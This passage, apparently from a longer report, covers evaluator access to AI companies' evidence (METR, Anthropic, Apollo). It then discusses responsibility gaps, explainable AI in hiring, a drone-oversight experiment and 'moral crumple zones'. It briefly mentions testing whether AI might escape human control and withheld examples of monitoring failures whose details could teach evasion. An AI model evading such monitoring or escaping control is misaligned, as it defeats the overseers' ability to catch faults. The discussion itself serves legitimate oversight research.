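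This time, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material, so readers know that something is missing but can't judge it. The October reviewers had seen far less but could publish everything they wrote. So giving an evaluator deeper access doesn't always give the public more information.

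Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that the redacted material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their AI research. This is a better reason for secrecy than the Polish ministry had for hiding its points, because faster AI research is one of the dangers under review. Secrecy also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material would have been dangerous to publish. Under the EU Court's ruling on credit scores, an authority or a court weighs such claims, but here the right to redact belonged to Anthropic, whose model was under review.

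In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because their verdicts alone are not enough. She points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. If the evidence were published, outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust them to make every difficult judgement correctly. Competing companies could learn from one another's safety methods, and scientists with less to gain from rapid development could join the debate. Publication would also make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

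Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Her proposal would have mattered in October, when a few withheld examples changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring. But publishing such examples in full might show others how to evade the monitoring. A company could reduce this conflict by publishing the number and severity of the failures and giving the details only to evaluators.

Anthropic says it already discloses a great deal at its own expense. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei lists its long reports among the costly things it has done for safety. The company has also promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Mother Jones notes that this access remains at Anthropic's discretion, and METR cannot do this work without the company's cooperation.

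OpenAI has agreed to more specific terms with Apollo Research, one of four outside groups it signed up in November 2026. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

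## Whether an explanation makes the user responsible

METR wanted to see Anthropic's evidence to judge the company's claims, while other researchers want explanations mainly for the employee who makes decisions with a system's help. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that we often can't blame that employee for a wrong decision unless she could find out the reasons for the system's recommendation. Their argument is convincing for some disagreements between a person and a system. But an explanation doesn't give her time or authority, and it can make her the easiest person to blame.

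### The responsibility gap

The argument responds to a problem that Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. He starts from two conditions that most accounts of responsibility share. A person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose among suitable alternatives (the control condition). An ordinary machine's operating manual helps to settle who meets these conditions, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. She is then responsible for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

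Machines that keep learning after they are sold make it harder to hold the manufacturer or the user responsible. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody in the building told it to stay away. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for the loss, which leaves a responsibility gap.

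Many systems don't learn in this way. The tools at Urbanside, for example, could not change after approval. Baum and colleagues argue that a gap can arise with fixed systems too, because even a thoroughly tested system can fail on an unusual combination of facts that nobody foresaw. A developer may also have built the best system possible, knowing that it would still make rare mistakes. Such a mistake can wrong someone even though the developer is not at fault.

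Their solution is for the system only to recommend and for a person to make each decision. Matthias had dismissed this idea in a footnote about a program that detects lung cancer. The program was meant for places without a specialist, and he thought that if an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machines.

### Herbert, April and the unexplained ranking

Baum and colleagues develop their argument with an invented case. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill a senior position, and one of the applicants is April, a Black woman. If an automated system excluded her because of her race and gender, they think she should be able to blame someone, partly because people who risk blame have an incentive to be careful. They also appeal to justice. Unlike harm from a natural disaster, the harm to April would come from a system that people built and chose to use.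 Answerability alone would not be enough for them, because they want April to have someone she can rightly resent, who would have to admit the wrong and make amends.

To be responsible, Herbert must know what he is doing as well as have the final decision. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak accident, electrocutes a neighbour does not know that she is hurting anyone. Similarly, if Herbert follows an accredited system that he has good reason to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. An explanation could change this. If it listed her college, hobbies and postcode as important factors, he might notice that the college is historically Black and check how the system ranked similar applicants.

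In a second version of the case, Herbert disagrees with the system. He reads the ten best applications himself and puts April among the top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so following either ranking would be arbitrary. He doesn't know whether he would wrong April by rejecting her or harm the company by continuing to consider her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision.

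Baum and colleagues also argue that the recommendation is pointless if Herbert and the system agree, and deprives him of the knowledge he needs if they disagree. The first claim is too strong, because agreement can give Herbert good reason to be more confident. If each answers yes or no, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 68 percent of cases and be right in 94 percent of those. In the other 32 percent of cases, each is equally likely to be right, and Herbert has the problem that Baum and colleagues describe.

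### What the explanation would have to contain

They propose a "reason explanation", which gives the considerations that mattered most for the recommendation, how much each counted, and how they affected one another. Herbert could then see whether he and the system disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about what a fact implies.

In a more elaborate example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree and as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, described as a man of low moral character, agrees that the degree no longer counts but sees an advantage in hiring someone from a rich, well-connected family.

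A counterfactual explanation, the kind the EU Court suggested for credit scores, would not show him where they disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant needs 50 points. April has 45 but would have had 55 without the bribe. The system may have cancelled the 10 points she would otherwise get for Yale, or it may have kept them and deducted 10 for dishonesty. Either way, the explanation would be that she would have passed without the bribe. If Herbert learns that April knew nothing about the bribe, he should ignore a deduction for dishonesty, which would bring her back to 55. But he should not restore cancelled points for Yale, because the university still admitted her for money.

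Such an explanation is hard to get from a neural network, which may not have reasons in the ordinary sense. Baum and colleagues therefore count any information as a system's reason if it plays the right part in producing the output. Some of them defend this usage in a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems* (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues), which starts from the observation that people use AI systems because they work so well.

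One proposal is to build a simpler model that makes nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants, and to read the reasons from that model. An existing method called LIME works similarly. It might show, for example, that a program labelled an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture, and the user would then know that something was wrong.

However, Babic and colleagues warned about this kind of imitation. Suppose the simpler model cites April's lack of experience, but the original relied on her postcode. Herbert still doesn't know that he is discriminating, so by the knowledge condition he is still not to blame. He is also less likely to investigate, because he thinks he knows the reason.

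### Whether Herbert needs an explanation

A track record can sometimes resolve a disagreement without any explanation. If the system is right 90 percent of the time and Herbert 80 percent, and their errors are again unrelated, the system will be right in 69 percent of their disagreements. Herbert then has a good reason to follow it. London argues similarly that doctors can rely on a well-tested treatment nobody fully understands.

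Baum and colleagues concede that a track record helps in some situations, but reply that the two records may be equally good, and that for tasks such as hiring it may be hard to establish a record at all. Hiring is difficult because the company can see how well the people it hired perform, but usually doesn't learn how well April would have done.

A good overall record can also hide discrimination, but separate tests for each group, like Amsterdam's, could reveal it. If Herbert knew that the system tended to underrate Black women, he would have reason to give more weight to his own judgement of April, even without knowing why it ranked her as it did.

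Herbert can also investigate the case himself, as the lung radiologists at Urbanside did. He could interview April, ask her how long she intends to stay, and call her former employers.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* summarises a similar dispute among doctors and philosophers about medical AI. Supporters of explanation say that clinicians are liable for an unexplained tool's mistakes, but have no reasoning to refute if they want to depart from its advice. Opponents reply that the tool is only one part of an assessment, and that doctors routinely use magnetic resonance imaging without being able to explain how the scanner works. The comparison is weaker for tools that give only a ranking. A radiologist can examine the image a scanner produces, but a bare ranking gives Herbert nothing to examine except April's application,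 which he has already read.

Herbert also isn't necessarily blameless just because he can't tell who is right. He knows he can't tell, so if he rejects April when a phone call might have settled the matter, she can blame him for not calling. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that people can be indirectly responsible for harm that results from failing to stay informed. But this means Herbert can be responsible in some sense without having received an explanation.

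"From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that explanations are only one good way to ensure responsibility, though in some situations they are the best or even the only way. That claim is easier to defend than the paper's conclusion that in many cases where Herbert, its example of a user, disagrees with the system, he can be directly responsible only if he has a suitable explanation.

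### Knowledge without time or power

An explanation may also not be enough to make the user responsible. Suppose Herbert can read the system's reasons but has two minutes for each application and needs a director's approval to change a ranking. He may find out that the system is treating April unfairly and still be unable to do much about it. The explanation helps with the knowledge condition but not with the control condition, which Baum and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

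Baum and colleagues discuss time pressure mainly as a feature of the task. A self-driving car in an emergency may have no time to hand over control to a person, let alone explain the situation to her. Baum and colleagues think it may be acceptable to leave a responsibility gap if such cars are much safer than human drivers. They expect such cases to be rare.

But employers also create time pressure, as Cigna did. If Herbert's company gives him less time for each application, he is less able to use an explanation, even though the task is the same.

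Jabbour's heat maps indicated the models' bias but did little to help clinicians. If having an explanation available is enough to satisfy the knowledge condition, the maps still made these clinicians easier to blame.

Baum and colleagues offer a partial answer. If Herbert doesn't know that models can discriminate, he may not understand a warning sign in the explanation. He may then not be responsible, but whoever failed to prepare him for his role may be. Many of Jabbour's participants did not know about this kind of bias, so in a real hospital their employer would bear some of the responsibility.

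The same reasoning should apply to time. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a paper on responsibility in medicine, describes the knowledge condition as covering what a person should know or could reasonably be expected to know. It isn't reasonable to expect Herbert to know something he could have learned only by spending ten minutes he didn't have.

Even with enough time, people may stop paying attention. Studies of pilots, drivers and industrial operators have found that people supervise a machine least carefully when it is reliable most of the time but not always. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. This happens to experts as much as novices, and training helps little. The better the hiring system's record, the less likely Herbert is to read its explanation carefully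 when the system is wrong.

Some philosophers therefore want to divide a decision into parts, instead of asking a person to supervise all of it. A machine would handle the parts it does clearly better than people, and a person would handle the rest without checking the machine's work. For example, a program could verify applicants' qualifications while Herbert conducted the interviews. He would still have a demanding job, and he would not need an explanation of how the program verified a degree. He would not be responsible for its mistakes either, so the company would have to answer for deciding that the program was reliable enough to work alone.

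These philosophers are more cautious about a machine that is not that good, but they don't rule out using it. A tool with obvious faults can still be useful if it has information that people lack, and people are less likely to trust it blindly. The danger grows as the tool improves, because its users may become less watchful before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### An experiment with a failing drone

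Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how having a choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

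Participants could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions, depending on their group. A simulated AI system had greyed out the others as unsafe. In the first nine rounds, it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. Afterwards, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

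People with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. There were no significant differences among the three groups that had a choice. To compare the groups, the researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all N participants' answers and calculates a number, H, that grows as the groups' average ranks move apart. The number of options accounts for a share of the variation in ranks equal to

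H / (N − 1)

The table applies this formula to the published results.

| Judgement | H | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

The study's abstract says that judgements of the system's responsibility did not change, but its results show a small, statistically significant difference. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

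The number of options affected people's sense of responsibility much more than their sense of understanding what happened. This suggests that an explanation would do little to make someone with no alternative feel responsible, but the experiment did not test this directly because it varied the options, not the explanations. The participants also had no special training, and no real drone was at risk.

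Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. In the last round nobody could have saved the drone, but people who had a choice felt more responsible than those who didn't. A company could therefore make employees feel responsible by offering them several options, even if none of them would help. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

Faas and colleagues also found that only the group with a single option made better decisions than the others, and in that group the AI had effectively decided already. Participants could still reject the action, but across all groups they rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. They question whether human oversight should be required when a safer design leaves the overseer without responsibility and her involvement adds little.

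### Moral crumple zones

Outsiders can also attribute too much responsibility to the person at the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

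Elish does not deny that the pilots made a serious mistake and should have been able to correct it. But American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although the manufacturer had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them. The stall warning also shows that more information doesn't always improve understanding. It was correct whenever it sounded, but the pilots could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

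The press also focused on operators after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators had shut off pumps supplying cooling water, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, and they misjudged it from a related reading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

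Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. By the time newspapers reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software, and the newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. She examined only a few well-known accidents, so her article can't show how common the pattern is.

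Baum and colleagues and Elish discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while that software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Baum and colleagues call the driver the most obvious candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. They consider it an advantage of human oversight that at least one person is easy to identify, whereas Elish thinks this makes the operator vulnerable.

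The view that an explanation can make the user responsible has a reasonable defence. Companies can still be indirectly responsible if they could have done more to prevent harm. A person who sees the system's reasons may also be able to show that the system is faulty and that its developer is to blame. And the knowledge condition for responsibility protects operators who had no way of knowing what was wrong.

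But this protection weakens as soon as the company supplies an explanation. A company could add a sentence to each recommendation, leave the workload as it was, and say that its employees had all the information they needed. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum, now warn against oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They say an overseer needs both understanding and the power to intervene, and they list time and resources among what an organisation has to plan. These additions make the argument much stronger, but the company can't meet the new requirements by improving the explanation.

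### Whether opacity is a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that someone can be held responsible for a system even when it is complex. In his view, the people who build or operate a system have always decided that it is good enough for some purpose. Even if nobody can follow the system's calculations, others can ask for the reasons behind that decision and find out what the system had to achieve, which alternatives its makers rejected, and how they tested it. Kroll calls it malpractice to apply machine learning to data without an adequate reason to think the result is suitable. Doctors also have to meet a professional standard, even though they can't foresee every outcome.

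This weakens one of the premises about Herbert. Baum and colleagues say that developers often can't easily test for bias because they lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation. Kroll's reasoning suggests that someone has to justify the decision to use a hiring system without such a test. Amsterdam obtained data on applicants' nationality to test for bias, and a hiring company might be able to collect similar data from volunteers.

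Kroll also doubts that explaining individual outputs is the right remedy. He imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed people are more likely to repay. A loan officer might receive a faithful explanation that an applicant's clothes lowered her score. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and the lender should have rejected the model before a loan officer used it.

He claims that no system is wholly inscrutable. He means that a company that releases a model it has difficulty understanding has made a choice, and others can ask it to defend that choice. He does not mean that someone can trace every output to its cause, so his claim is less optimistic than it may seem, given how much difficulty Anthropic has in understanding its models.

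Part of the responsibility gap remains. A developer who has tested for bias and met every reasonable standard may still have built a system that occasionally treats someone like April unfairly. Herbert might notice, because he can read her whole application and the developer can't. But if careful tests on thousands of applicants missed the fault, it seems harsh to blame him for missing it in April's application.

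### What the applicant is owed

In this argument, the system gives its reasons to Herbert and not to April. Baum and colleagues think she deserves an explanation, and note that Herbert could use the system's reasons to give her one. But their proposal doesn't ensure that he does, or that his employer lets him. EU law gives some applicants their own right to an explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether there is also a moral right to one.

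People who defend a right to an explanation argue that people need to know which rules an institution applies to them, and why it has those rules, to protect their own interests. This need also arises when humans make the decisions without computers. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials prosecute a man without ever telling him what he is accused of.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* objects that automated systems can't easily provide what people hope to gain from explanations, and perhaps can't provide it at all. It recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. This would help April if the company's figures showed that it rejected Black women more often than other equally qualified applicants. But even good figures could not show whether the company had treated her own application fairly, and someone would have to review it again to find out. April may also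 care more about that second review than about having someone to resent.

Neither approach requires Herbert to take all the responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that clinicians, medical institutions, programmers and their companies share it. Each party may then blame the others, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. This is easier to avoid if each party has to answer for its own decisions. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight among people who correct single outputs, developers who look for problems across many outputs, and compliance officers who enforce the rules.

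The table applies this principle to April's case. It covers answerability, not legal liability.

| Who | What they can answer for | What April could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The data and design, the tests, known weaknesses, and the faithfulness of any explanations | Did you test whether the system underrates Black women? |
| Deployer (Herbert's company) | The decision to use the system for hiring, monitoring its results, the rules for overriding it, and what applicants are told | Why did you trust this system to rank applicants, and who can review my case? |
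| Manager who sets the workload | Time for each application, targets, training, and what happens to staff who disagree with the system | How long did Herbert have for my application, and could he change the ranking without getting into trouble? |
| Operator (Herbert) | How he used the time, information and authority he had, and his own reasons for the decision | Why did you reject me after putting me in your top three? |
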